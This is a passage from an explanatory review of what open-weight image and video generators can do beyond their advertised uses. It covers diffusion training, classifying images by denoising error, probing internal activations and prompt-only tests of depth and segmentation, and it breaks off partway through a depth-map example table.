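# Unadvertised capabilities of open-weight image and video generators

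## What are open-weight generators, and what counts as an unadvertised capability?

Image and video generators are machine-learning models that produce images or video from text, other images, or both. A generator is open-weight when anyone can download its trained parameters (the weights), run them and alter them, regardless of what the licence permits. Companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and the German start-up Black Forest Labs publish open-weight generators and market them for making posters, product pictures, storyboards and short films. Many of these models can also extract information from a picture, such as by outlining every pedestrian in a street scene or estimating how far away a wall is, and others can be used as the base for a model that can. An unadvertised capability is something a model can do, or can be made to do with little effort, that its developer did not present as a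 use.

### How the models work

Diffusion underlies most of today's image generators, according to Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*, a review of the models available on 1 October 2026. Training a diffusion model means teaching a neural network to undo damage. The developer takes a captioned picture, mixes random noise into it, and trains the network to predict what went in. In flow matching, a newer variant that the FLUX models use, the mixture is a straight blend:

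$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\varepsilon$$

Here $z$ is the clean picture, $\varepsilon$ is noise of the same size, and $t$ runs from 0 (no noise) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the caption $c$. It learns to predict the direction that leads from the picture to the noise, by minimising the squared error

$$\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, c) - (\varepsilon - z)\rVert^2$$

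over a very large number of pictures and noise levels. Older diffusion models blend on a different schedule and usually predict $\varepsilon$ itself, though simple algebra converts one prediction into the other.

Generation runs the process backwards. The program starts from pure noise, computes the network's prediction and moves a small step away from the noise, then repeats the prediction and the step until a clean picture remains. The number of steps varies. In the timings accompanying Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026), the base model takes 50 steps and a faster "distilled" version takes 16.

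The denoiser works with a text encoder and an autoencoder. The text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors that steer the denoiser at every step. The autoencoder compresses images so that the denoiser doesn't have to process millions of raw pixels. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) describes an autoencoder as a pair of networks, an encoder that compresses an image $x$ into a smaller code $z = f(x)$ and a decoder that rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x} = g(z)$. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. A variational autoencoder adds a penalty that keeps the codes close to a smooth bell-shaped distribution, so that a randomly drawn code still decodes to something sensible. The denoiser works only on codes, and the decoder turns the last one into pixels. Any fine detail the autoencoder discards is missing from the output, which matters when the output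 should be an exact outline.

FLUX.2, which Black Forest Labs released in November 2025, has all three parts. *Black Forest Labs releases Flux 2 image models with open weights* (Holguin, 2025) describes a flow transformer as the denoiser, a variational autoencoder, and a 24-billion-parameter vision-language model, Mistral 3, to process the text.

A text-to-image model needs only a prompt. An editing model also takes an existing picture, which it can process in two ways. In Qwen-Image-Edit, according to NVIDIA's *qwen image edit* catalogue page, the picture goes both to Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model that captures what it shows, and to the autoencoder, which captures how it looks. If an editing model correctly marks "the cup behind the laptop", some of that ability may therefore come from the vision-language model, which had already been trained to interpret images, rather than from what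 the generator learned.

Video models apply the same method to sequences of frames. The autoencoder typically compresses groups of frames together, and the denoiser removes noise from the whole clip at once, so each frame constrains the others. Besides text, a video model may accept a first frame to animate, a pair of keyframes to connect or a clip to continue. Some now produce sound in the same pass. In *Taking Trainium3 to the Track*, Corvoysier (2026) used LTX-2.5, an open-weight model from Lightricks, to generate ten-second clips with sound in 22 to 23 seconds each.

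### What open weights permit

A company that hosts an image generator controls what happens between the prompt and the picture. *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway* (2026) compares eight generators, five open-weight and three proprietary. The open-weight models received the exact prompt, and the experimenters could fix the random seeds. The proprietary models rewrote the prompt internally, and only Ideogram returned the rewritten text. A score for a hosted generator may therefore partly measure the language model that rewrites the prompts.

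A researcher who has the weights can also pass a photograph through the denoiser, record the activity of any internal layer, and check whether a simple function can read depth or object boundaries from it. Another method uses likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to a given image. Neither method requires the generator to produce an image. Shirvani shows that the exact likelihood is infeasible to compute for models with hidden codes because it would require summing over every code that could have produced the image. Researchers therefore use a bound or an approximation, which for diffusion models is based on denoising error. They add noise to a photograph, measure how well the network removes it with the caption "a cat" and then with "a dog", and take the caption with the smaller error as the answer.

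Open weights also let users train a model further. They can change all the parameters, or leave them fixed and train an adapter, a small set of added weights often called a LoRA. Black Forest Labs built the base version of FLUX 3 Image Klein for further training, and adapter training worked in common tools from the day of release. Black Forest Labs reports that one of the compressed builds fits on a consumer graphics card with 8 GB of memory, which is enough to run the model but not necessarily to train it.

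All of these are forms of elicitation, meaning any procedure that brings out an ability. A company that hosts its model can monitor for some of them and close a user's account, but once it publishes the weights it cannot recall the copies. Wu and colleagues point out that local use is outside hosted moderation, so the remaining controls are licences, hardware limits and the law.

Open weights are a weaker condition than open source, which usually also means that people are free to use the software for any purpose. The European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry records that users of FLUX.2 [dev] must pass an access gate on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and that the licence is non-commercial. The entry also reports finding no list of data sources for the base model. This is a serious gap for the study of unadvertised capabilities, because outsiders who cannot inspect the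 training data cannot rule out that it contained examples of the task they are testing.

### The main families in late 2026

Models in the same family can differ in whether their weights are open, because makers often publish one version and offer another only as a paid service. Alibaba released the weights of its Wan 2.1 and Wan 2.2 video generators in 2025, but launched Wan3.0 in August 2026 as a hosted service priced per second of video. 凤凰网科技's *阿里云发布Wan3.0视频生成模型* (2026) lists turning slides, teaching material and business reports into video among Wan3.0's uses. Wu and colleagues list Alibaba's image model Qwen-Image 2.1 as open-weight, under a research licence, and Qwen-Image 3.0 Pro as hosted. TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026) describes the open version as a single model for generating and editing images.

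Black Forest Labs has two open-weight lines in current use. FLUX.2 [dev] has 32 billion parameters. FLUX 3 Image Klein, from October 2026, has 5.6 billion, and the company offers it for text-to-image generation, editing, and work from up to ten reference pictures. The newest model, FLUX 3.1 Image, falls outside the definition of open-weight. The company licenses its weights to businesses that want to fine-tune them, and proposes the model for product catalogues, virtual try-on, concept art and storyboards (Black Forest Labs, *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image*, 3 December 2026).

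Other open image models include HunyuanImage-3.0, which Tencent offers for text-to-image generation, and Baidu's ERNIE-Image. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) presents ERNIE-Image as a tool for realistic and design-oriented pictures.

Lightricks aims LTX-2.5 at film production. gen-ai.news' *LTX-2.5* (2026) describes it generating scenes of several shots in one pass, editing real footage, and exporting in a format that visual-effects studios use. 第一财经's *通用视频模型MiniMax H3正式开源* (2026) reported that MiniMax, a Chinese company, opened the weights of its H3 video model on 3 August 2026. MiniMax intends H3 for customers in advertising, online retail, branding and games, according to 凤凰网科技's *MiniMax发布全模态生成模型H3* (2026).

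### Four ways a capability can relate to what the developer published

The stated uses above are nearly all about making or changing pictures. What else a model can do falls into one of four cases, depending on what its developer has published and what a user must do to get the result:

- Advertised. Black Forest Labs promotes FLUX 3 Image Klein for editing pictures inside a box that the user draws.
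- Documented in a technical report but not promoted. Qwen-Image can estimate depth, a task its developers trained it on and described in their report, while their launch publicity was about posters and lettering.
- Undocumented at release but available by prompt. Google launched the hosted video model Veo 3 as a film-making tool, and its researchers later got it to segment objects with prompts alone.
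- Reachable only by further training. *Open Vision Banana* (2026) is a recipe that turns public image generators into models for segmentation, depth and surface direction.

The term "unadvertised capability" covers everything a model can do beyond its advertised uses, including capabilities the developer has documented. Documented capabilities count because a technical report and a product page have different readers. On Qwen-Image's model card, Qwen (2025) puts text rendering and image editing first, and the launch post on Hugging Face advertises "stunning graphic posters with native text". NVIDIA, which also distributes the model, mentions depth estimation and drawing a scene from new viewpoints in its catalogue description, but the launch post mentions neither.

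The sorting says nothing about how an ability arose. MAGI-2, a 480-billion-parameter video model from the Chinese start-up Sand.ai, can fill in a sudoku grid on video when given only the instruction and a picture of the puzzle. The company describes this as an unexpected result of scale, and it also put the feat in its launch publicity, according to 量子位's *顶尖商用级AI视频每秒只要5毛！中国开源新势力拿下全球第一* (2026). That makes it an advertised ability, however it came about. (Sand.ai has promised the weights but had not released them at launch.)

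A capability can be unadvertised in one version of a model and advertised in the next. *FLUX 3* (Black Forest Labs, July 2026) lists action prediction among the model's abilities and presents a robot-control model that the company built on the same base with the firm mimic robotics. A year earlier, using a FLUX model to help steer a robot arm would have been an unadvertised use. Any list of unadvertised capabilities therefore needs a model version and a date.

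The hardest question is how much further training to allow. Almost any large network can learn to estimate depth with enough data and computing power, so success after that much training would reveal little about the original generator. The word "cheaply" in the definition is meant to exclude such cases, but there is no agreed threshold. A related term, latent capability, means an ability that the model's representations already support but that ordinary prompting does not show. Light training may uncover a latent capability or teach a new one, and the final score alone is not enough to distinguish the two. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026), the study of a closed Google model that inspired the open recipe, argues that the training uncovers a latent capability.

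### Tasks and scores

Most of the evidence concerns perception tasks, which extract information from an image or video. Researchers usually compare generators with specialist models, which are built for a single perception task or family of tasks. Examples include Meta's SAM 3 for segmentation and ByteDance's Depth Anything 3 for depth and geometry.

A generator outputs pictures, so testers often ask it to paint its answer and then decode the colours with a fixed rule, a method that can be called prompt-and-decode. For example, they ask the model to paint every car red and everything else black, and the rule converts the colours into a mask. The rule may also map brightness to distance for depth, or treat the red, green and blue values as three coordinates for surface direction.

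Segmentation means assigning pixels to objects or categories. In semantic segmentation, every pixel gets a class such as "road" or "person". In referring segmentation, the model marks whatever a phrase describes, such as "the woman left of the bus". Scores for both are based on intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true masks share divided by the area they cover together. Depth estimation predicts each pixel's distance from the camera, and surface-normal estimation predicts the direction the surface faces at each pixel.

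| Score | Calculation | Example | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| mIoU (semantic segmentation) | IoU for each class over the whole test set, averaged across classes | Road 0.90 and person 0.50 give 0.70 | Higher |
| gIoU (referring segmentation) | IoU for each image, averaged across images | One image at 0.90 and one at 0.10 give 0.50 | Higher |
| cIoU (referring segmentation) | Sum of all shared areas divided by sum of all combined areas | 9,000 of 10,000 pixels and 10 of 100 give 0.89 | Higher |
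| AbsRel (depth) | Average of the error divided by the true depth | A wall at 4 m, estimated at 5 m, gives 0.25 | Lower |
| delta-1 (depth) | Share of pixels whose estimated and true depths differ by a factor below 1.25 | 4.4 m for a true 4 m passes; 6 m fails | Higher |
| Angular error (surface normals) | Angle between estimated and true directions, as a mean or median over pixels | A level floor, estimated as tilted by 10°, gives 10° | Lower |

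The gIoU and cIoU examples describe the same two images. The model found a large object and almost entirely missed a small one, which gives a gIoU of 0.50 and a cIoU of 0.89. A model that is good only with large objects will therefore score much higher on cIoU. In object detection, "GIoU" usually means generalised IoU, a different measure for boxes.

A grey-scale depth picture has no units, so testers often fit one scale and one offset per image to the true depths before they compute the error, a step called affine alignment. Suppose the true distances to three objects are 3, 5 and 7 metres and the model's values are 1, 2 and 3. Doubling the values and adding one gives a perfect score, although nobody could tell from the output alone that the nearest object was three metres away. The aligned score therefore tests only relative depth. It cannot show that a model provides metric depth, in real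 units, which a robot needs in order to stop before a wall.

### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Papers in this field often describe results as zero-shot, but they use the term for two different experiments. In a prompt-only test, researchers give the released model an instruction and score its output, with no further training. In a held-out-dataset test, they train a model on the task and then test it on a benchmark whose data they left out of the training.

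*Need We Teach Foundation Models What is a Generative Image?* (2026), which compares detectors of AI-made images, has a clear example of the held-out kind. The experimenters trained or calibrated every detector on FF++, a collection of manipulated face videos, and then tested it "zero-shot" on OpenFake, which contains pictures from generators such as Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. The detectors had already been taught to separate real from fake, so the result measures how well that skill carries over to new data and cannot show that they had it before they were taught.

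Prompt-only tests come closer to showing that, but they don't rule out task exposure, which happens when the developer puts examples of the task into the original training data. Qwen-Image, for example, would count as zero-shot in a prompt-only depth test, even though its developers had already trained it on the task.

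## Why would learning to generate pictures teach a model to see?

A denoiser is trained only to predict the noise in a damaged picture, not to name objects or judge distances, but there is a reason to expect it to learn perception anyway: perception helps it predict heavy noise. When the noise is light, a network can do well by smoothing out specks, because neighbouring pixels tend to look alike. When the noise is heavy, little of the picture survives, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean pictures that fit the remaining traces and the caption. If the network's activations encode that a grey smear is probably the far end of a street, where cars should be small, there are fewer pictures to average over and the error shrinks. According to this argument, representing objects, layout and geometry becomes the most efficient way to keep reducing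 the error across billions of training pictures.

The idea is older than today's generators. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, trace it to a paper by Geoffrey Hinton titled "To Recognize Shapes, First Learn to Generate Images". Picture editing also hints that it is right. A diffusion model can turn a dog into a cat without changing its pose, which seems to require some record of where the dog's eye is, as Tang, Jia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Emergent Correspondence from Image Diffusion*. *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* argues that generative training plays the same foundational role in vision that language-model training plays for text.

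A more modest explanation is that generators have only memorised which pixel patterns go with which words. In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried to decide between the two explanations by scoring captions, reading internal activations, and training small models under controlled conditions. The models they tested are now several generations old, so the scores are out of date, but later work still relies on the methods.

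### Scoring captions by denoising error

The practice of choosing the caption with the smallest denoising error rests on Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of a picture given a caption into the probability of a caption given the picture. For a picture $x$ and candidate captions $c_1, c_2, \dots$,

$$p(c_i \mid x) = \frac{p(c_i)\,p(x \mid c_i)}{\sum_j p(c_j)\,p(x \mid c_j)}$$

If every caption is equally likely beforehand, the terms $p(c_i)$ cancel and only the likelihoods $p(x \mid c_i)$ remain. The lower bound that stands in for them treats each denoising step as a draw from a bell curve, and the logarithm of a bell curve's height falls with the squared distance from its centre. Added up over the steps, the bound consists almost entirely of squared denoising errors. Li and colleagues dropped one small term and the weights on the different noise levels, which left

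$$\log p(x \mid c) \approx -E(c) + \text{constant}, \qquad E(c) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\varepsilon}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

Here $x_t$ is the picture with noise $\varepsilon$ mixed in at level $t$, and $\varepsilon_\theta$ is the network's prediction of that noise. The constant is the same for every caption, so it cancels too:

$$p(c_i \mid x) \approx \frac{e^{-E(c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{-E(c_j)}}$$

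Suppose the scaled errors for "a cat", "a fox" and "a dog" are 10.2, 10.9 and 12.0. Subtracting 10.2 from each gives 0, 0.7 and 1.8, and doesn't change the final probabilities. The exponentials of their negatives are 1, 0.50 and 0.17, and dividing each by their sum, about 1.66, gives probabilities of about 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The ranking is more reliable than the percentages, because the dropped weights set the scale of the errors and the bound may be tighter for some captions than for others.

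The method works only if it tests every caption with the same noise, because some draws of noise are much harder to remove than others, whatever the caption. Suppose one draw adds 3 to the error. If all three captions are tested with it, their errors rise equally and "a cat" still has the lowest. If only "a cat" is tested with it, that caption's error becomes 13.2 and the right answer drops to last place. Li and colleagues found that even thousands of separate draws per caption did not separate the classes reliably, whereas the difference in error between two captions under the same draw was fairly steady. Clark and Jaini (2023), in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers*, arrived at the same method independently. They found that sharing the noise cut the number of samples they needed roughly a hundredfold, and that discarding implausible captions early cut it by another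 factor of eight to ten.

Classifying images this way still takes a lot of computation. To identify one of 37 breeds of cat and dog, Li and colleagues tried every breed 25 times, then gave the best five another 225 trials each. That is 2,050 runs of the network for one photograph, about as many as it takes to generate 40 pictures at 50 steps each. It took 18 seconds on an RTX 3090 graphics card. A photograph from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, took about 1,000 seconds. Both teams presented the method as a way to study generators and did not recommend it as a practical classifier.

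Li and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 2.0, an open-weight image generator. They mainly compared it with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions, and OpenCLIP, a larger open version. The table gives the percentage of photographs each method classified correctly.

| Test set | Stable Diffusion, denoising error | Stable Diffusion, classifier trained on one layer | CLIP ResNet-50 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
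|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 87.3 | 75.9 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| Aircraft | 26.4 | 35.2 | 19.3 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet | 61.4 | 56.6 | 58.2 | 76.8 |
| ObjectNet | 43.4 | 10.2 | 40.0 | 69.2 |

The generator beat the small CLIP model and lost to the large one on all four sets. The two Stable Diffusion columns show that its score depends heavily on how the experimenter extracts its answers. On ObjectNet, which has household objects in odd positions, the same generator scores 10% with one method and 43% with the other.

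The model probably didn't get most of these scores by memorising test pictures. Li and colleagues found that under 1% of the pet photographs and 3.4% of the ImageNet ones would have passed the size, attractiveness and safety filters used to select Stable Diffusion's training data. Nearly all the aircraft pictures would have passed, yet the generator did worst on them. However, the training captions named the things in the pictures, so classification is close to the reverse of the training task. Success at it is therefore weaker evidence for the general argument than success at something captions rarely mention, such as depth.

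A fairer contest uses the same training data on both sides. Li and colleagues ran it with DiT, a generator trained only on ImageNet, and got 79.1% on ImageNet photographs. Conventional classifiers trained on the same pictures scored between 70.3% and 81.2%. On ImageNet-A, a set chosen because it fools an ordinary classifier, DiT reached 30.2% and the best conventional model 20.8%. (The advantage did not extend to two other shifted test sets.)

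Clark and Jaini tested for knowledge that generating pictures should require. One test used pictures with a misleading texture, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. Imagen, a closed Google generator, named the shape correctly 84.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 51.6% for CLIP. In another test, the model had to choose between a caption such as "a small sphere and a large cube" and the same caption with the sizes swapped. When the captions paired shapes with colours, Imagen scored 100%, Stable Diffusion 85% and CLIP 54%, where guessing gives 50%. When they paired shapes with positions, Stable Diffusion scored 49%, so it could link colours to objects but showed no sign of telling left from right. Researchers have since used the same scoring to test video models on physics.

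### Reading the internal activations

Denoising error can reveal only what a caption can express. To get information about individual points or pixels, researchers use the network's activations. They add noise to a photograph, as in training, and save the list of numbers that a middle layer computes for each position in the picture.

Tang and colleagues used these lists to match points between pictures. Given a point $p_1$ in one picture, they chose the position in the other picture whose list was most similar:

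$$p_2 = \arg\min_p \; d\big(F_1(p_1),\, F_2(p)\big)$$

$F_1$ and $F_2$ are the activations for the two pictures, and $d$ measures the angle between two lists of activations. The rule has no trainable parts, so the ability to match points must come from the activations. On SPair-71k, a benchmark of 12,234 picture pairs that tests matches such as the left ear of two different cats, the rule placed 59.5% of points correctly with Stable Diffusion 2.1. It placed 41.4% correctly with OpenCLIP's activations and 36.7% with those of DINO, a model trained on unlabelled pictures without generating any. Tang and colleagues also tried a generator trained, like DINO, on ImageNet without labels. It scored 52.0%, so Stable Diffusion's larger training set can't explain its whole advantage over DINO.

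Tang and colleagues used some labelled data to choose the layer and noise level. The best settings depend on the task, so they searched for the ones that did best on SPair-71k. They ran the same kind of search for the rival models, which makes the comparison reasonably even, but someone without labelled pairs would not know which layer to use.

Depth has no such simple matching rule, so Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, trained linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a fitted weight and adds up the results, so it does very little computation of its own. They generated 1,000 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and kept 617 after discarding those that were corrupted, explicit or flat. For labels, they used MiDaS to estimate the depth in each finished picture and TRACER to outline the main object. After training on 246 pictures, the probes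 recovered the outline in the other 371 with a Dice score of 0.85 (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas, so that 1 is perfect). The typical depth error was 0.47. Probes on a copy of the network with random weights had a Dice score of 0.30 and a depth error of 0.95.

Generation took 15 steps, and the main object's outline was readable inside the denoiser at the second, when the picture still looked like static. The layout of a hotel room was readable there at the fifth step, while MiDaS, applied to the half-finished picture, failed until the eleventh. Chen and colleagues also probed the autoencoder, and its Dice score at step 5 was only 0.15, compared with 0.84 for the denoiser, so the information came from the denoiser's own processing.

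A successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. A layer with a thousand numbers per position may carry traces of depth as a by-product that no later layer depends on. The random-weight control rules out a different problem, that a flexible probe might find a pattern in any large set of numbers.

Testing whether the model uses this information requires changing it and seeing whether the output changes too. Chen and colleagues shifted the outline of the main object by 90 to 120 pixels in each direction. They then adjusted the denoiser's activations during the first five steps until the frozen probe's output matched the shifted outline, and continued generation with the same prompt and starting noise. If the outline were only a by-product, the object should have stayed where it was. In 1,855 trials, the new object overlapped the shifted outline with a median Dice score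 of 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original picture. Shifting the depth map also worked, reducing the median mismatch from 1.02 to 0.63.

This is good evidence that one early generator used a simple map of the scene to compose its pictures, and it counts against pure memorisation of pixel patterns. But the control was partial, and the model generated all the pictures itself. The probe comparisons of 2026 bear on the separate question of whether the same map appears when the network processes a photograph.

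### Hidden capabilities in concept space

Both methods find abilities that a user typing prompts would never notice. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) asked when during training this gap between what a model can do and what prompts reveal appears. Nobody can answer this for a commercial generator because the training data are too large and too poorly known, so the researchers built a world small enough to control.

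Park and colleagues trained a small diffusion model on 32-by-32-pixel pictures of coloured circles. The training set had 2,048 pictures each of large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. The prompt was a few numbers that specified colour and size. The researchers described every picture by its position in a concept space, with one axis for colour and another for size, and tracked where the model's attempts at a small blue circle landed during training. The attempts first drifted towards one of the familiar combinations, then turned sharply towards the position for small blue circles.

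Park and colleagues tried three ways of getting the model to draw a small blue circle at saved points during training. Ordinary prompting reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps in some of the five runs and failed in others. Strengthening the "blue" part of the model's internal code for the prompt and weakening the "large" part worked in all five runs from about step 6,000. So did "overprompting", which means asking for a more extreme blue than any in the training data. None of the three worked before the sharp turn. The researchers concluded that the model acquires the ability suddenly and that ordinary prompts begin to trigger it later, if at all.

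Some details narrow the finding. The paper describes the adjustment as an intervention in activation space, but its appendix shows that it acts on the embedded prompt, before the layers that process the picture. Overprompting needs no access to the weights and elicited the hidden ability with an unusual prompt where the usual one failed. The alternative methods also had more attempts. Overprompting was scored on the best of five settings, and the internal adjustment could be tried at sixteen combinations of strengths.

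Results on photographs of faces were less clear-cut. One model was trained on men with and without hats, but only on women without hats. In two million training steps, it never produced a woman in a hat from an ordinary prompt, though adjusting its internal code began to work at around 500,000 steps. When smiling replaced hats, the model's outputs moved toward the missing combination, but it never fully learned it.

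The hidden capability here was drawing a new combination, and the experiment did not test perception. It does show, in a case where the training data are fully known, that a failed prompt is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. Park and colleagues also found that the model learned a concept faster when changing it changed the picture more, for example when the shades of red and blue differed more. If this also holds for large generators, they should be slower to learn anything that affects few pixels, even if it matters a lot to a person looking at the picture.

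### Can a model generate what it cannot recognise?

*The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) proposed that a model can be good at generating outputs without being equally good at understanding them, where understanding means answering questions about an output or picking the right one from several. It reported support for this in both language and vision, though results varied by task. If that is right, a model's ability to generate good pictures is only weak evidence that it can perceive images well.

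*Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply* (Jeong, Uselis and colleagues, 2025) identified a weakness in the vision experiments, which used one model, such as Midjourney, as the generator and another, such as CLIP, as the recogniser. A gap between two models shows little about either. Jeong and colleagues instead used denoising error, so that the same network both generated and recognised images, and tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.0 and 3-medium on 33 tasks from ten benchmarks.

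The results made the 2023 findings look somewhat less impressive. CLIP models usually did better than the generators, particularly at recognising and counting objects, though version 3-medium did better on spatial position. Version 3-medium makes much more accurate pictures than its predecessors, but it averaged 39% on the recognition tasks, compared with their 43%.

To find out why, Jeong and colleagues had each model classify its own pictures. They generated images from prompts such as "a parking meter left of a teddy bear", had three people remove the failures, and asked the model to choose the true prompt over versions with "right of", "above" or "below". On their own pictures, the better generators were also the better recognisers, with a correlation of 0.77. All three models were less accurate on pictures from the other Stable Diffusion versions. Accuracy fell most for 3-medium, by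 33 to 40 percentage points on colour and spatial tasks. Some of these figures are based on very few pictures. Only six of the 400 that version 1.5 made to test position passed the human check.

Recognition in these models therefore seems to depend heavily on whether the picture looks like something the model would produce. Part of the loss in accuracy comes from the scoring. For version 3-medium, many noise levels gave no useful signal on unfamiliar pictures. When Jeong and colleagues used 5% of the labelled data to learn new weights for the noise levels, the model's accuracy on one colour-and-shape task rose from 63% to 98%. Using labels means this is no longer a prompt-only test, but with so few adjustable numbers, the labels are unlikely to have taught the skill from scratch.

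Several later tests of unified models, which both answer questions about pictures and draw them, find a gap in the opposite direction. *GIR-Bench* (2025) reports that such models often have the knowledge a picture requires but fail to use it when they draw. It attributes this partly to designs like Qwen-Image's, in which a capable language model passes its results to a separate image generator through a narrow connection. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) also reports a significant gap, after adding new facts to the part that handles understanding and checking whether they appeared in the pictures.

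According to *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), models built only for understanding consistently beat unified models on comprehension tasks. The gap between understanding and generation is widest in models of middling overall ability and narrower in weaker and stronger ones.

None of these gaps settles whether learning to draw helps a model to see. *UniG2U-Bench* (2026) points out that most benchmarks test answering and drawing separately, so they cannot detect whether one supports the other. It has each unified model answer a question directly and then again after generating a picture, but this only tests whether drawing helps at the moment of answering. Finding out whether learning to draw helps requires comparing what models learn under different training objectives.

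### Do other ways of training give better features?

Generating pictures is only one way to learn from them. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a model from Meta that learns from unlabelled images without reconstructing their pixels. Very simple readers can use its frozen activations for segmentation, depth estimation and tracking. The paper compares these activations with those of other leading image encoders but not with those of generators, so it can't show which approach is better.

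Akarken, Kupyn and Rupprecht (2026), in *MMDiff*, compared FLUX.1 [dev], a 12-billion-parameter generator from Black Forest Labs, with DINOv3. They froze FLUX.1 and trained small decoders, totalling about 36 million parameters, to turn its activations into segmentations and depth maps of real photographs. For DINOv3, they also fine-tuned the model itself.

| Source of features | Segmentation, PASCAL VOC (mIoU) | Depth, NYU (AbsRel) | Depth, NYU (delta-1) |
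|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1, frozen | 78.90 | 0.1175 | 0.951 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned | 83.09 | 0.1288 | 0.945 |
| Both, frozen | 84.95 | 0.1164 | 0.952 |

The generator was slightly better at depth and clearly worse at segmentation, and the combination beat either alone. (The paper's text gives the combined segmentation score as 84.44, which doesn't change the ranking.) This gain suggests that each kind of training captures something the other misses.

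The method of reading the activations affected the score more than the choice of model did. FLUX.1 scored 50.20 on segmentation with a single, almost noise-free reading, and 78.90 when readings at four noise levels were combined and attention maps for chosen words were added. Akarken and colleagues credit most of this rise to the extra noise levels, and their abstract gives the gain as 28.7 points. But with the attention maps already in place, the extra noise levels raise the score from 63.77 to 78.90, or about 15 points. That gain is still large, so earlier studies that read a single noise level probably underestimated their generators.

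The set-up favours FLUX.1 in two ways. It is more than a hundred times the size of the DINOv3 model in the combination. It also received a caption of each photograph from Gemma 3, a vision-language model, and a caption that mentions a dog and a sofa reveals part of the answer to a segmentation test. This objection applies less to the depth result, since captions seldom give distances.

In theory, predicting pixels may be a poor way to learn from video, because a pixel loss penalises every error alike and so makes a network use capacity on texture and lighting that are irrelevant to what is happening. Park and colleagues' finding that models first learn what changes the most pixels is consistent with this. Meta's V-JEPA models instead learn by predicting an abstract description of a hidden part of a clip. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues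 (2026) compared two V-JEPA models with VideoMAEv2, which fills in missing pixels, and VideoPrism, which learns partly from text. All four models were the same size, stayed frozen and had identical readers.

The V-JEPA models separated similar actions better and lost less accuracy when the video was blurred or noisy. When a clip was played backwards, they were also the most likely to switch their prediction to the opposite action, such as from pushing to pulling. Their score for such switches was 2.4 times that of VideoMAEv2. In a simulated robot task, planners using V-JEPA features succeeded almost every time, while planners using features from the other two models failed in most episodes.

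The four models had different training data, which Alrasheed and colleagues could not equalise without retraining them all. They found that an older V-JEPA, with about a tenth of the data, performed nearly as well as its successor, so the amount of data is probably not the main cause. VideoMAEv2 fills gaps in a single pass, without text or the range of noise levels that proved so important in FLUX.1, so it is not a generator in the usual sense. This is a bigger obstacle to applying the result here than the differences in training data. The comparison of GenCeption with V-JEPA and VideoMAE, covered with the results on fine-tuning, is more directly relevant to video generators.

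## What can open-weight image models do when they are only prompted?

Reading a denoiser's activations requires the weights and some programming, but anyone who can run an image editor can ask it to paint a depth map. Three studies from 2026 measured how well this kind of prompting works without further training. The best open editors estimated surface direction and relative depth fairly well, but were much worse at finding the object that a phrase describes. The model with the best depth scores had probably already been trained on that task.

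*Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners* (Liu, Lin and Chen, May 2026) tested Qwen-Image-Edit, FireRed-Image-Edit from the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu, and LongCat-Image-Edit from the Chinese delivery company Meituan. *Let RGB Be the Language of Vision* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, July 2026) tried the same three editors on more than 20 tasks and benchmarks. Its method is called RINO, for "RGB In and RGB Out", because it treats every task as turning one picture into another.

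*Are Image Generators Zero-Shot Perceivers?* (Di, Wang and Xie, September 2026) introduced ProbeGen, which compares 20 models on 11 benchmarks, using 500 pictures from each benchmark. The models include closed generators, specialist models and language models that can read images. Qwen-Image-Edit and FLUX.2 [dev] are the only generators in the results tables with open weights.

The makers of these editors do not advertise perception. *FireRed Image Edit 1.0* (2026), for example, presents FireRed as a tool for editing, restoring old photographs and virtual try-on.

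### From a prompt to a score

Liu and colleagues prompt the editor to turn a photograph into a grey-scale depth map, with nearby objects bright and distant ones dark. The editor returns an ordinary colour picture. A program resizes it to match the photograph and reduces each pixel's red, green and blue values to a single brightness:

$$L = 0.2126\,R + 0.7152\,G + 0.0722\,B$$

These are the standard weights for high-definition television, and they work even if the greys have a slight tint. Affine alignment then fits $aL + b$ to each photograph's true depths by least squares, where $a$ is the scale and $b$ the offset. Suppose three editors paint the same room and a tester reads off the brightness of four objects:

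| Object | True depth | High-contrast map | Pale map | Reversed map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 2 m | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Table | 3 m | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Door | 4 m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Wall | 6 m | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

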